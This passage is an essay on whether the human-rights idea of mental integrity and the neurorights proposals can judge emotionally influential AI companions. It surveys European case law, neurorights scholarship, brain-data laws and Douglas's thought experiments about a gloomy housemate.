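# Mental integrity as a standard for judging emotionally influential AI systems

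## What are mental integrity and cognitive liberty, and which AI systems are in question?

Many people now talk to chatbots about how they feel. Suppose someone opens one every night after work, and its replies are warm and refer back to last week's troubles. After some months, this person sleeps better, looks forward to the chatbot more than to seeing friends, and has some new opinions about their marriage and their boss. The conversations have changed the person's mind, including their moods and attachments as well as their beliefs. It is harder to tell whether anyone has wronged them. Friends, therapists, novels and advertisements change people's minds too, and hardly anyone wants to forbid all of that. Anyone who has to judge such a system, such as a regulator or the company's own designers, therefore needs a standard for telling acceptable influence from wrongful influence.

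One possible standard for judging emotionally influential AI systems comes from human rights law and the philosophy around it. *Mental integrity* is a person's interest in, or right to, a mind that others do not interfere with. *Cognitive liberty* is a person's freedom to direct their own mind, including the freedom to use or refuse technologies that change it. In *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, the legal scholar Ligthart (2025) treats mental integrity as a negative right, which obliges others not to interfere, and cognitive liberty as a positive freedom, which enables a person to act.

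Mental integrity and cognitive liberty can conflict. If a company secretly tuned its chatbot so that users felt miserable whenever they logged off, users would object that it had violated their mental integrity. If a government banned adults from using such chatbots, they would object that the ban violated their cognitive liberty, and the government might well reply that it was protecting their mental integrity.

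Definitions of mental integrity vary. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, survey several of them. Lavazza defines it as the individual's mastery of his mental states and brain data, while Birks and Buyx worry about someone creating or altering a person's desires without engaging that person's autonomous thought. Tesink and colleagues find a rough consensus that the right protects against at least some forms of non-consensual mental interference. *Mental interference* here means the kind of influence that the right forbids, as opposed to ordinary influence, and writers disagree about where the line falls. Most of them had brain devices in mind, whereas a chatbot influences people through words. Mental integrity and cognitive liberty are both among the four "neurorights", which scholars proposed in response to technology that reads or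 alters neural activity.

Both ideas also overlap with *freedom of thought*, an existing human right to form and hold thoughts. Lawyers usually treat it as absolute, meaning no public interest can outweigh it. Ligthart gives indoctrination, brainwashing and re-education camps as standard examples of violations, and a growing body of legal scholarship extends the right to cover manipulation. Freedom of thought and cognitive liberty both protect people's control over their own thinking, though cognitive liberty adds a claim to the tools for changing it. Mental integrity covers more of the mind than thought. If a chatbot left its user anxious every evening without changing any of their opinions, the case would fit mental integrity more naturally than freedom of thought. This wider scope makes mental integrity a weaker right, since other interests can usually outweigh it.

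### Where human rights law protects the mind

Three human-rights texts mention mental integrity by name. Article 3(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to "respect for his or her physical and mental integrity". Article 17 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives people with disabilities the same right "on an equal basis with others". Article 5(1) of the American Convention on Human Rights gives every person the right to respect for their physical, mental and moral integrity.

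These provisions are short, and Tesink and colleagues observe that neither the Charter nor the disability convention explains what mental integrity consists of. The second paragraph of the Charter article, which *Article 3* by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) reproduces in full, concerns medicine and biology, covering informed consent, eugenics, the sale of body parts and cloning. According to Ligthart, however, the EU's network of independent experts on fundamental rights reads the article broadly, and its examples include "strong noise" as well as brainwashing.

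The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, and the European Convention on Human Rights do not contain the phrase "mental integrity", so lawyers find the protection in other rights. Article 7 of the Covenant prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, including grave attacks on the mind. Article 9, on security of person, covers less severe injury to body or mind. Article 17 protects privacy, which lawyers take to include bodily and mental integrity. In the European Convention, the main source is Article 8, the right to respect for private life. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention, has held that Article 8 protects mental integrity, which it also calls "psychological" or "moral" integrity.

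The protections differ in strength. Freedom from torture is an *absolute right*, so no reason can justify overriding it. Privacy and private life are *qualified rights*, which a state may limit for good enough reasons. Qualified rights matter most for chatbots, because very little that a comforting program does could come close to torture.

An *infringement* of a qualified right interferes with what the right protects, and a *violation* is an infringement that has no justification. In Ligthart's example, police who take a suspect's blood for DNA analysis without consent infringe the suspect's right to private life, but this may be justifiable if they need the evidence. In general, an infringement is justified only if it has a basis in law and is necessary for and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or the rights of others. More severe infringements need stronger reasons.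 By the same logic, a chatbot that kept steering a distressed user towards a crisis line after the user had told it to stop might infringe mental integrity without violating it.

All of these are legal rights, which exist because a treaty, statute or court established them. A *moral right* holds whether or not any law backs it, and several philosophers defend a moral right to mental integrity. Human rights law mainly governs how states treat people, and the European Commission's *Know your rights* explains that national authorities must follow the Charter only when they implement EU law. How far human rights law applies to companies is a separate legal question. A company could therefore wrong its users morally without breaching any human right that a court would enforce.

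### The "sufficiently adverse" threshold

The European Court of Human Rights applies Article 8 to effects on a person's mind only if they are "sufficiently adverse". Insults can be enough, as in *F.O. v. Croatia* (2021). In September 2011 a mathematics teacher at a state school shouted at a seventeen-year-old who had come late to class, calling him a moron, an idiot and a fool. He called him a fool again on two later days. A hospital psychologist found that the harassment had given the boy an acute anxiety disorder. Croatian prosecutors dismissed his complaint, saying the insults were not intense enough.

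The Court disagreed and found a violation of Article 8, because the authorities had not responded adequately. It relied on the emotional distress, the presence of other pupils and the teacher's position of trust in holding that the article applied. Two of the seven judges, Wojtyczek and Paczolay, dissented. They insisted in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that an attack must reach a certain level of seriousness and that not every act that adversely affects someone's moral integrity counts.

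The European Court of Human Rights (2021) also examined under Article 8 a woman's complaint that bullying at work had affected her psychological integrity and that the authorities in Montenegro had failed to protect her. Ligthart cites a case in which the Court held that the media had harmed a man's psychological integrity by publishing defamatory statements about him and sexual photographs of him. The Court does not require a psychiatric diagnosis.

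The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar "threshold of severity" to hostile public statements, and a 2023 case against Russia, summarised in the Court's guide to Article 8, gives some idea of how it interprets this vague phrase. Officials had made aggressive remarks about LGBTI people in general. Although the applicants were not the direct targets, the Court found the threshold met after considering the history of public hostility, the tone of the remarks, the influence of the speakers and the size of the readership.

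These cases are relevant to chatbots because the harm came largely through words and, in the Croatian case, the speaker's position of trust was a factor. A user who confides in a chatbot every night also trusts it, though none of these courts had to decide whether that is the same kind of trust.

The case law is much less clear about pleasant effects. Ligthart asks whether making people happier, more attentive or less aggressive would count as "adverse", and finds the threshold too undeveloped to answer. The Court is far stricter about the body. A cheek swab taken without valid consent infringes bodily integrity, although it takes seconds and usually causes no suffering. If the Court treated minds the same way, improving someone's mood without their consent could infringe mental integrity. This gap is a problem for applying the threshold to AI, since making people feel better is a large part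 of what these products are for.

### AI companions and other affective systems

An *affective system* infers, expresses or responds to emotion. Examples include software that guesses a caller's mood from their voice and chatbots that help people manage depression. Among affective systems, *AI companions* raise the issue of mental integrity most sharply. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, often in an intimate social role. It makes sense to include chatbots that people use this way even if they weren't designed for it, since the report cites research in which people slid into a relationship with an ordinary assistant while using it for work.

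Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, from May 2025, describes how dedicated companion apps work. Users choose a personality and can write a backstory that serves as the companion's memory. Some pay $10 to $20 a month for more control over its appearance, traits or voice, and the app Replika can charge extra to make the companion a partner or spouse. The companion shows empathy at any hour by agreeing with the user, recalling earlier conversations and asking questions. Some features are designed to keep people on the app. Two minutes after the law researcher Claire Boine installed Replika, it sent her a message saying it missed her and offering a selfie.

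Estimates of how many people use AI like this depend heavily on the survey's wording. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that only 4% use them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Younger adults do so more often, and one in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

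*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adults who are online use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. These uses include romantic chat, company when lonely, advice on personal matters and amusement, so the 27% is not really comparable with the 4%.

Other groups report more use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Need seems to matter as well as age. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support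 or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share is almost half.

Such systems can change a person's mood, attachments and beliefs. On mood, 59% of the users in the Elon survey agreed that AI gives them the support they need. When Gottfried and colleagues surveyed the wider public, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt respondents' happiness or relationships. Some Replika users, however, said on an online forum that they became unhappy when the app wrote that it was lonely and missed them.

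A third of the users in the Elon survey consider their AI a friend. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the researcher Jaime Banks heard from dozens of its users, many of them in deep grief. They knew the chatbot was not a real person, but they told her that their feelings about the connection were real.

Belief is the least visible of the three. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 67% of companion users had gone to AI for health and lifestyle advice, 41% for help with finances and 31% for help with family issues. AI had helped 11% explore whom or what to vote for. These figures show where AI could influence people's views, but they don't show that it did. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help and their own opinions moved towards the ones it suggested.

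Four terms are easy to confuse. *Frequent use* refers only to how often or how long someone uses a system. *Attachment* is an emotional bond, like the one that made Soulmate's users grieve. *Emotional dependence* means relying on a system for comfort or to manage one's mood, and finding it hard to do without. *Addiction* is compulsive use that a person cannot control and that continues despite the harm it does.

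Most users may not even reach the first of these. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular companion users, described in Scientific American, only 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. But a small share of a very large user base is still a lot of people. Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about a million of its 700 million weekly users. Bengio and colleagues present the figure as evidence of emotional dependence, but OpenAI was looking for signs of attachment, and people can be very attached to something without depending on it.

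## Do the neurorights proposals cover systems that work through conversation?

Neurorights were first proposed in response to brain devices. By 2017, researchers could tell from a person's brain activity, with 70% accuracy, whether they were about to add two numbers or subtract them, and companies were selling headsets that record the brain's electrical signals. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, argued that human rights law should respond to neurotechnology as it had to genetics. In 1997, an international declaration on the human genome had recognised a new right not to know one's own genetic information.

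Ienca and Andorno proposed four rights. Cognitive liberty, in the negative sense they use, is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects the information that a device records from someone's brain. Mental integrity protects people from unauthorised and harmful changes to their neural processes. A criminal would violate it by erasing a victim's memories, or by taking over the signals that steer a brain-controlled wheelchair. Psychological continuity protects a person's sense of identity from disruption by others. Ienca and Andorno cite a study of patients with electrodes implanted in their brains, in which one patient said "I feel like a robot" and more than half felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the surgery.

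### Three conditions for a threat to mental integrity

Ienca and Andorno count an action as a threat to mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signalling, happens without the person's informed consent, and results in physical or psychological harm.

Suppose again that a company secretly tuned its chatbot so that users felt miserable whenever they logged off. The users never agreed to this, and misery is a psychological harm, so the chatbot meets the conditions on consent and harm. But it fails the condition on direct access, because it affects users only through words they read and understand. The legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel, whom Ligthart quotes, call this *indirect influence*, which works through what a person perceives. *Direct influence* reaches the brain without passing through the senses, as a drug or an electric current does. They class conscious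 communication "in all its forms" as indirect. So this chatbot would not threaten mental integrity in Ienca and Andorno's sense, however miserable it made people.

The Croatian teacher who called his pupil a moron would not meet the three conditions either, although the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 covered those insults. This is an odd result for a proposal that set out to widen the right. On a more charitable reading, the conditions add protection against brain devices and leave the older protection unchanged. A chatbot would then fall under the older protection, and the 2017 proposal would add nothing to it.

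Ienca and Andorno leave out influence through words largely because of a difference in degree between older methods and the new devices. They accept that interrogators pried into minds long before brain scanners existed, and that drugs and hypnosis threatened mental integrity long before brain stimulation did. But interrogation reaches the mind only through "proxy-processes such as speech", and they consider drugs and hypnosis less reliable and less selective than the new devices. Hypnosis is an awkward example for them, because a hypnotist works largely by talking and so ought to fail the direct-access condition just as a chatbot does. Their argument also depends on how well the weaker methods work, and they were writing before large language models made fluent conversation with a machine ordinary. If such conversation turned out to change moods or beliefs reliably, this reason for concentrating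 on devices would be much weaker.

Of the four rights, psychological continuity comes closest to covering a chatbot. Violating it does not require harm, and one example of a violation involves advertising. Neuromarketing firms, which study how consumers' brains respond to products, have tested images shown for less than 30 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to notice. These images enter through the eyes, so at least one of the four rights extends to influence through the senses. The right might also seem to cover a companion chatbot that slowly reshaped its user's habits and preferences.

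There are two obstacles, though. First, the advertisement works only because nobody sees it, whereas the user reads every word the companion writes. Second, Ienca and Andorno describe the right as protection against changes that others make with neurotechnology. A company that refined its companion by measuring brainwaves might therefore come under the right, while one that reached the same design by counting clicks would not, even though users could not tell the two products apart.

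The 2017 version of mental privacy protects information only before a person expresses it in speech or writing, so it doesn't cover a secret that someone types to an AI companion. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) describes a broader right that also covers mental information inferred from "proxy data", which could include a user's messages.

### Proposals that do not depend on a device

In 2014, Bublitz and Merkel proposed a right to *mental self-determination*. As Ligthart presents it, everyone has a right to control their own state of mind because people own themselves. Others must therefore refrain from severe interference that works by "undermining mental control or exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses". This applies whether the interference comes by electrode or by text message. A company would be exploiting such a weakness if it learned which users feared abandonment and had its AI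 companion threaten to leave whenever they considered cancelling. The right is hard to apply because many salespeople exploit small weaknesses, and somebody has to decide when that becomes severe.

Ienca quotes the second half of the philosopher Andrea Lavazza's definition of mental integrity as "mastery", under which nobody may read, spread or alter a person's mental states and brain data without consent "in order to condition the individual in any way". Lavazza was writing about neural prostheses, but altering someone's mental states does not require a prosthesis, so the definition covers a manipulative chatbot. Read literally, it also covers a friend who cheers you up so that you will come to a party.

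Another problem with mastery is that nobody has it. Zohny and colleagues, whom Ligthart discusses, observe that thoughts and desires mostly arise unbidden. Bublitz and Merkel similarly concede that people cannot concentrate at will or change a belief just by wanting to. Zohny and colleagues therefore interpret mastery as freedom from other people's interference. This is more realistic, but it again raises the question of which influences count as interference.

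The best-known list comes from the Neurorights Initiative at Columbia University, the forerunner of the NeuroRights Foundation. It grew out of an article in *Nature* by 25 researchers led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering. Ienca credits the article with shifting the discussion from scholarship to campaigning. *Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz, 2022) reproduces the Initiative's five rights: to personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias.

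Most of the proposed neurorights do not cover systems that work through conversation. The right to free will protects against "unknown manipulation from external neurotechnologies", and the right to mental privacy covers data from measuring neural activity. The right to personal identity is less clear, because it would forbid "technology" in general to disrupt the sense of self, but the accompanying explanation is about neurotechnology that connects people to digital networks. Only the right to protection from algorithmic bias plainly applies to chatbots, since it concerns machine learning of every kind, but a companion chatbot that manipulated all its users equally could still satisfy it.

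The legal scholar Nita Farahany goes much further. She defines cognitive liberty as self-determination over one's own brain and mental life, an update of liberty for the digital age in which neurotechnology is one case among many. It includes the right to alter one's own mind and to consent to or refuse changes by others, though society may weigh this liberty against its downsides. In 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target voters, Ienca and Effy Vayena had already proposed a version of cognitive liberty that was not limited to devices. It covers manipulation through social media, whether or not the manipulation impairs the brain.

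Both of these versions cover chatbots. Cognitive liberty can also count in a companion's favour, because an adult who decides to use one is exercising self-determination. A regulator who relied on cognitive liberty would need a way to distinguish users who direct their own minds with a companion's help from users whom the companion directs. Farahany's definition points the regulator to the right question but is too general to help much in answering it.

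### Laws that protect brain data

Lawmakers mostly followed the device-based idea. Chile went first, amending Article 19(1) of its constitution through Law 21.383 of 2021 (Moreira and Vilaça, 2026, *Neurorights*). The amendment's general part requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their lives and their physical and mental integrity, while its special part requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

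Chile's Supreme Court upheld this protection in August 2023, according to *Cognitive frontiers*. The case, *Girardi v. Emotiv*, was about Insight, a headset that records electrical activity in the brain. Moreira and Vilaça report that the Court stressed that a company needs specific and informed consent to process brain data. It was also concerned that others might re-identify users from their data, reuse it without permission, sell it or use it for surveillance. All of this is about what a company may learn and keep. The headset records the brain without altering it, so the Court did not have to decide how far a product may go in changing a user's mood.

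A Chilean user with a complaint about an AI companion could try relying on the general part of the amendment, which mentions mental integrity but not the brain. The special part looks less promising. Read literally, "information that comes from brain activity" would include anything a person types, but a court would surely read it more narrowly.

Colorado and California define neural data too narrowly to cover what a system infers from conversation. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) compares the two definitions. Colorado's covers device-processable measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system. California's covers data from measuring nervous-system activity and expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. A companion app's guess about a user's mood would rest on neural data if it came from a brain-sensing headset, but not if it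 came from the user's messages.

Horiuchi sees some sense in drawing the line there, because everyone can recognise a brain measurement and the line keeps mental privacy from extending to every impression one person forms of another. But the line also offers a way around the law. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score labelling a job applicant "emotionally unstable". The score does the applicant the same damage whether it comes from a wearable brain sensor or from old social media posts, but the rules on neural data apply only if it comes from the sensor. Horiuchi presents this as a risk and does not claim that companies already avoid the rules this way. Such scores can also be inaccurate, and an employer could still reject an applicant because of one. In one study, language models estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts, and the estimates had an average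 correlation of only .29 with their self-reports.

Other Latin American proposals vary more in their wording. Moreira and Vilaça describe a Brazilian bill that would ban forced brain modification and non-consensual mind reading, and a separate constitutional amendment that would protect mental integrity and require algorithmic transparency. A complaint about a chatbot would fit the amendment much better than the bill. Both were still before Congress in April 2026. The Argentine province of Misiones has already passed a short law that protects "mental autonomy" as well as neural activity and neural data.

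### UNESCO's wider definition

UNESCO has taken a broader view of the data. In November 2025 its 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It is not binding, but governments can use it as the basis for national policies (UN News, 2025).

Horiuchi highlights four of its paragraphs. Paragraph 17 recommends that governments apply the same ethical principles to neural data and to non-neural data from which someone can infer a mental state. Paragraph 83 recommends regulation in tiers based on risk. Paragraphs 85 and 86 recommend that states consider treating all such data as sensitive personal data. They also recommend safeguards for companies' use of it, including when a company requires it for access to a service, shares it without a proper legal basis or an explicit opt-in, or uses it to target advertisements without prior, free and informed consent.

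Chat logs fit this description well. Suppose a companion app inferred from conversations that a user was lonely, and the company sold that fact to a dating service. The company would not have sold neural data as Colorado and California define it. The Recommendation would still treat the information as sensitive data that deserves protection, because it puts more weight on what is learned about the user than on the instrument used to learn it.

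Paragraphs 17, 85 and 86 still deal with knowledge of the mind rather than influence on it. A companion could make someone dependent without any profile leaving the user's phone. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* mentions that the Recommendation also raises concerns about products that influence behaviour or foster dependency. But the Recommendation's subject is neurotechnology, and according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the companies that should consider it are those "involved in neurotechnology". The maker of an ordinary chatbot could reasonably reply that it is not one of them.

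### Objections to new rights

Bublitz, who wrote with Merkel in defence of mental self-determination, thinks human rights should protect the mind but wants the campaign for neurorights to stop. Bublitz objects to adding five new human rights to the list, and mainly criticises the Neurorights Initiative rather than Ienca and Andorno.

Human rights are powerful because there are few of them, and Bublitz fears that they will lose their force if every important interest becomes a human right. Another downside of new rights is that they limit what a democratic majority may decide. Very strict protection for brain data, for example, could obstruct useful research. *Neurorights for Incarcerated Persons* (2022) raises the related concern that adding too many human rights makes them harder to enforce.

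Ienca and Andorno anticipated the charge of rights inflation. They accept that a proposed right must pass a test, and they cite the international lawyer Philip Alston's criteria. A new human right should reflect a fundamentally important value, add to existing law rather than merely repeat it, be able to attract wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. They believe their four rights pass. Bublitz applies Alston's criteria to the Initiative's list and concludes that all five rights fail. He finds the rights to identity and free will too vague and the right to mental privacy redundant. Ienca has since moved some way towards the critics. He calls it most parsimonious to treat neurorights by default as new interpretations of existing rights, and as new rights only if they pass such tests. Mental integrity is fairly safe from the charge of inflation in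 any case, because it is already in the EU Charter and two other treaties.

The Initiative argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights contains nothing to deal with neurotechnology, because nobody in 1948 could have imagined it. Bublitz replies that this does not follow, since drafters make human rights abstract so that they will apply to cases nobody foresaw, and courts and treaty bodies keep developing them. Many others now take this view, which *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* describes as the dominant position in the literature. Rollnert-Liern (2026) traces the debate's move from cognitive liberty to an adaptive reading of freedom of thought. ODIHR's *Freedom of Thought and AI* (2025), a policy brief from the OSCE, Europe's main intergovernmental security organisation, deals with AI and neurotechnology together under that existing right.

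On the other side, Blasi Casagran, in *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe*, argues that European human rights instruments leave substantial gaps because their drafters did not have neurotechnology in mind. Moreira and Vilaça add that in Brazil, if protection depends on interpretation, judges have to work out its limits case by case, when the legislature could have set them in advance. This also matters for companion apps, because someone who has become dependent on one cannot wait years for a ruling. Moreira and Vilaça's point is a good argument for clear legislation, but legislation does not require a new human right.

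For conversational systems, I think the critics' approach of using the existing right to mental integrity is clearly better. That right covers a teacher's insults, so it can also cover a chatbot's messages, while a new right protecting people from neurotechnology would have to be broadened to include them.

A third complaint is that the definitions conflict, and much of the evidence for it comes from Ienca. Lavazza uses "mental integrity" to mean more or less the same thing as cognitive liberty, while Ienca and Andorno use it for a separate protection against harm. Yuste and colleagues treat agency, free will and freedom of thought as synonyms. The Initiative also promises people "ultimate control" over their decisions. Bublitz points out that sceptics about free will deny anyone has such control, so a court applying this right would face a dispute that philosophers have not settled in centuries.

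Ienca responds that scholars are converging, most of all on mental integrity, because it is already part of human rights law. This overstates the agreement. Scholars agree that the right exists, but the same article calls the difference between Lavazza's definition and the 2017 one "substantial", and only Lavazza's covers a chatbot. Ienca and Bublitz do agree that nobody has yet defined manipulation well enough. Bublitz adds that a right against manipulation would need a theory of what it is, and that repeating that people should not be manipulated does not help.

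*Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* argues that mental integrity and cognitive liberty are best understood as privileges rather than claims. In the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, a claim puts a duty on other people, while a privilege means only that a person has no duty to refrain from doing something. Privileges fit the freedom to use an AI companion, but they are a poor basis for a complaint against the companion's maker, because a privilege alone does not oblige the maker to do anything.

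The last objection is the most important one for chatbots. Bublitz accuses the campaign of *neuroexceptionalism*, the belief that whatever involves the brain is different in kind, and *neuroessentialism*, the belief that the real explanation of thought and behaviour always lies in the brain. A person's search history, movements and bank records can be just as revealing as brain data, so it is unclear why brain data should need its own rules. *Neurorights in the Constitution* finds the same beliefs among supporters of neurorights and in the proposed amendments. The reasoning is that our humanity is a product of brain activity, so protecting brain activity means defending humanity.

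Official bodies have tried to say what sets neurotechnology apart. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe call neural data "inherently sensitive" because it concerns the most intimate part of a person. In 2024 the advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council, quoted in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, listed four features: neurotechnologies can expose cognitive processes, alter thoughts directly, bypass conscious control or awareness, and give outsiders access to mental states without consent. Strictly speaking, words and images can do all of these except alter thoughts directly. A subliminal advertisement bypasses awareness, and a shrewd reader of someone's messages can learn a lot about their state of mind.

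Ienca and Andorno argue more convincingly that people can decide what to say and what to keep to themselves, but have no such filter for their brain signals, which a device might record without their noticing. This difference between a headset and a chat window justifies extra care with headsets. Horiuchi agrees, and treats invasive or hard-to-refuse measurement as something that can add to a company's duties. Conversation may still need protection, because people who confide in an AI companion choose their words but may not know what the company can infer from six months of conversation.

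### Are chatbots "quasi-neurotechnologies"?

Another way to bring chatbots under these protections is to reclassify them. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero's 2026 MediaLaws essay, *When the brain is the target*, calls AI chatbots and social networks "quasi-neurotechnologies". Mantelero argues that companies design these products around how the brain works and use that knowledge to steer behaviour, so the products can change how a brain functions without touching it. Mantelero criticises UNESCO for treating a brain interface as the defining feature of neurotechnology, and concludes that users of chatbots need a similar degree of protection. Freedom of thought would apply, and because that right is absolute, a system that interfered with it would be prohibited. The qualified right to mental integrity would also apply, for instance where a product exploits the effects of the brain chemical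 dopamine to create an addiction.

A company that tests thousands of versions of an AI companion and keeps the ones users find hardest to leave may find a very effective way to influence people without knowing any neuroscience. If protection applies only to systems that use electrodes, the company is exempt for a reason that has little to do with how its product affects users.

Every stimulus changes the brain, including a novel or a quarrel, which is why we can remember them. If changing the brain without touching it is enough to make something a quasi-neurotechnology, the label covers far too much. Requiring that designers intend the effect narrows it a little, but novelists and composers intend effects too.

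Mantelero concedes that many stimuli affect brain activity and responds by proposing a threshold, which a technology's design has undoubtedly crossed, in Mantelero's view, where people have become addicted or their mental health has worsened to the point of death. But in these cases the harm alone supports that conclusion. A judge can see that someone is addicted or has died without knowing anything about dopamine, and the essay cites no measurements of dopamine in chatbot users. This is another example of neuroessentialism, because it substitutes a brain-level explanation for facts that are easier to establish by asking how the person lived before and after using the technology.

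*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* extends neurorights to generative AI in a similar way. It warns that such systems may intrude on people's mental integrity. To support this, it points out that neurotechnologies can decode or manipulate mental states, but a claim about chatbots needs a separate argument.

The threshold also leaves most users out. A person might open a chatbot every night after work, sleep better and see less of their friends, with no addiction or death involved. Their brain would certainly have changed, but joining a choir would have changed it too, and we could not tell from a scan whether the company had wronged them.

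## Is there a moral right against interference with one's mind?

Human rights law protects mental integrity without explaining why anyone should have a right to it. If a company changes its users' moods without breaking a law, anyone who thinks it wronged those users needs a moral argument. The philosopher Douglas (2024) offers one in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*.

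Most people accept that we each have a moral right against interference with our bodies. This right helps explain why doctors need consent before they operate, and why strangers may not touch us as they please. Douglas argues that we have a similar right over our minds. He starts with a case in which someone seems to act wrongly, then considers other rights that might explain the wrong. None explains all of it, so he infers that a right against mental interference must explain the rest.

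A right against interference with one's mind could protect people in ways that a right over one's body does not. Nobody can change a mind without changing a brain, which is part of the body, but a change to someone's neurons could be too small to infringe their right over their body and still make a big difference to their mental life. Douglas compares the two rights to property in a book, where burning a copy infringes the rights of whoever owns the copy and plagiarising the text infringes the rights of whoever owns the content.

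Douglas uses "right" to mean only that other people owe you a duty. Strong enough reasons can outweigh that duty, as with qualified rights in human rights law. People can waive or forfeit the right, and trivial interferences may not infringe it. For example, turning on a light sends photons into everyone's eyes, but that hardly infringes anyone's right over their body.

Making someone believe it will rain by stimulating their brain interferes with their mind, whereas telling them the forecast merely influences it. Deception, threats and framing effects fall somewhere in between. To avoid arguing about these cases, Douglas starts with a condition that should be uncontroversial rather than a full definition: you interfere with someone's mind if you alter their mental states by purely physical means, with no mental process involved in producing the change.

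### Five cases about a gloomy housemate

In the first case, *Brain Stimulation*, your housemate Lucien has been feeling a little gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain. His mood is much better for a week. You knew in advance that the procedure would have no other effects, except those that come from his being less gloomy.

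Douglas thinks you have wronged Lucien, and most people would probably agree. Harm doesn't seem to explain the wrong, because Lucien ends up happier. This makes the case a useful test for AI companions.

One explanation is that Lucien had a *right to refuse* and you gave him no chance to use it. Douglas accepts this but thinks it is incomplete. If you tell a stranger to look at the beautiful sunset, you change his mental states without asking, but you don't wrong him. We seem to have a right to refuse only what some deeper right already protects us against, so Douglas looks for that deeper right.

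The right could be a *right to control* one's own mind. But Lucien's gloom may have been holding him back, in which case you have increased his control over his life as a whole. At most, he has lost some control over how gloomy he feels that week. In the second case, *Tumour*, a brain tumour keeps Lucien at a fixed level of gloom that he does not endorse and cannot change. Your current reduces the gloom. He had no control over it to lose, yet you still seem to have wronged him.

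Perhaps, then, Lucien has a *right to independence*, meaning that his mind should not be the product of other people's interference. In *Tumour*, your interference partly produced his mood. In the third case, *Spiked Coffee*, a barista has been secretly putting a gloom-inducing drug in Lucien's coffee after lunch. Someone else's interference already entirely produces his mood, so your current cannot make it any less independent, but using the current still seems wrong.

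A defender of autonomy could reply that the barista is irrelevant, because you have interfered with Lucien's thinking regardless of what anyone else did. A less gloomy Lucien may want to see his friends again, take up a hobby or change his career. You would then have infringed a *right against interference with autonomous thought*, which a person controls, or *with rational thought*, which responds to reasons.

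Douglas designed the fourth case, *Dream Modulation*, to rule this out. The barista's drug now affects only Lucien's dreams, in which he lies on his back and watches the clouds, feeling somewhat gloomy. The dreams have no plot or words, and he never remembers them. Your current makes them slightly less gloomy and has no effect on his waking life. The dreams involve no autonomous or rational thought for you to interfere with, but Douglas believes you still wrong Lucien, "at least mildly".

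That leaves the *right against bodily interference*, which you do infringe by attaching electrodes to Lucien's scalp without his permission. To test whether this is the whole wrong, Douglas adds *Mentally Inert Neuromodulation*, a case in which you change Lucien's neurons to a similar extent but leave his mental states unchanged. The case may be scientific fantasy, but it is possible in principle if different brain states can produce the same mental state.

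Douglas finds this less serious than altering the dreams, or at least a different kind of wrong. The effects on the body are similar, so they cannot explain the difference. A right against mental interference can explain it, because you change Lucien's mental states only in *Dream Modulation*.

The argument is ingenious, but the intuitions it relies on get weaker as it goes on. Most people are sure that it is wrong to attach electrodes to a sleeping housemate. But Douglas's conclusion depends on the claim that it is worse to brighten a dream the housemate will never remember than to rearrange his neurons to no effect, and far fewer people will be sure of that.

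A sceptic who feels no difference between the last two cases could accept only a narrower right against interference with autonomous or rational thought. That right would still matter for AI companions, because their users are awake and a change in mood can affect what they want and decide. But it would not obviously protect users from a low mood that never affected their thinking.

### Other explanations of the wrong

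Douglas considers whether a right over only part of the mind could explain *Dream Modulation*. For example, people might have a special right over the parts that make up their true self or their life story. But a drug-induced dream that Lucien never recalls is hardly part of his true self.

The right might instead protect the whole mind, but only against certain kinds of influence. Douglas thinks it would be just as wrong to use an unreliable device on Lucien, one that often failed and sometimes worked too well, even though you could not control his mood with it. A right that protected people only against others *controlling* their minds would not rule this out. Douglas also denies that you could excuse yourself by pointing out that Lucien knew about your plan and never got around to locking his bedroom door, as you could if the right covered only influence that is *hard to avoid*.

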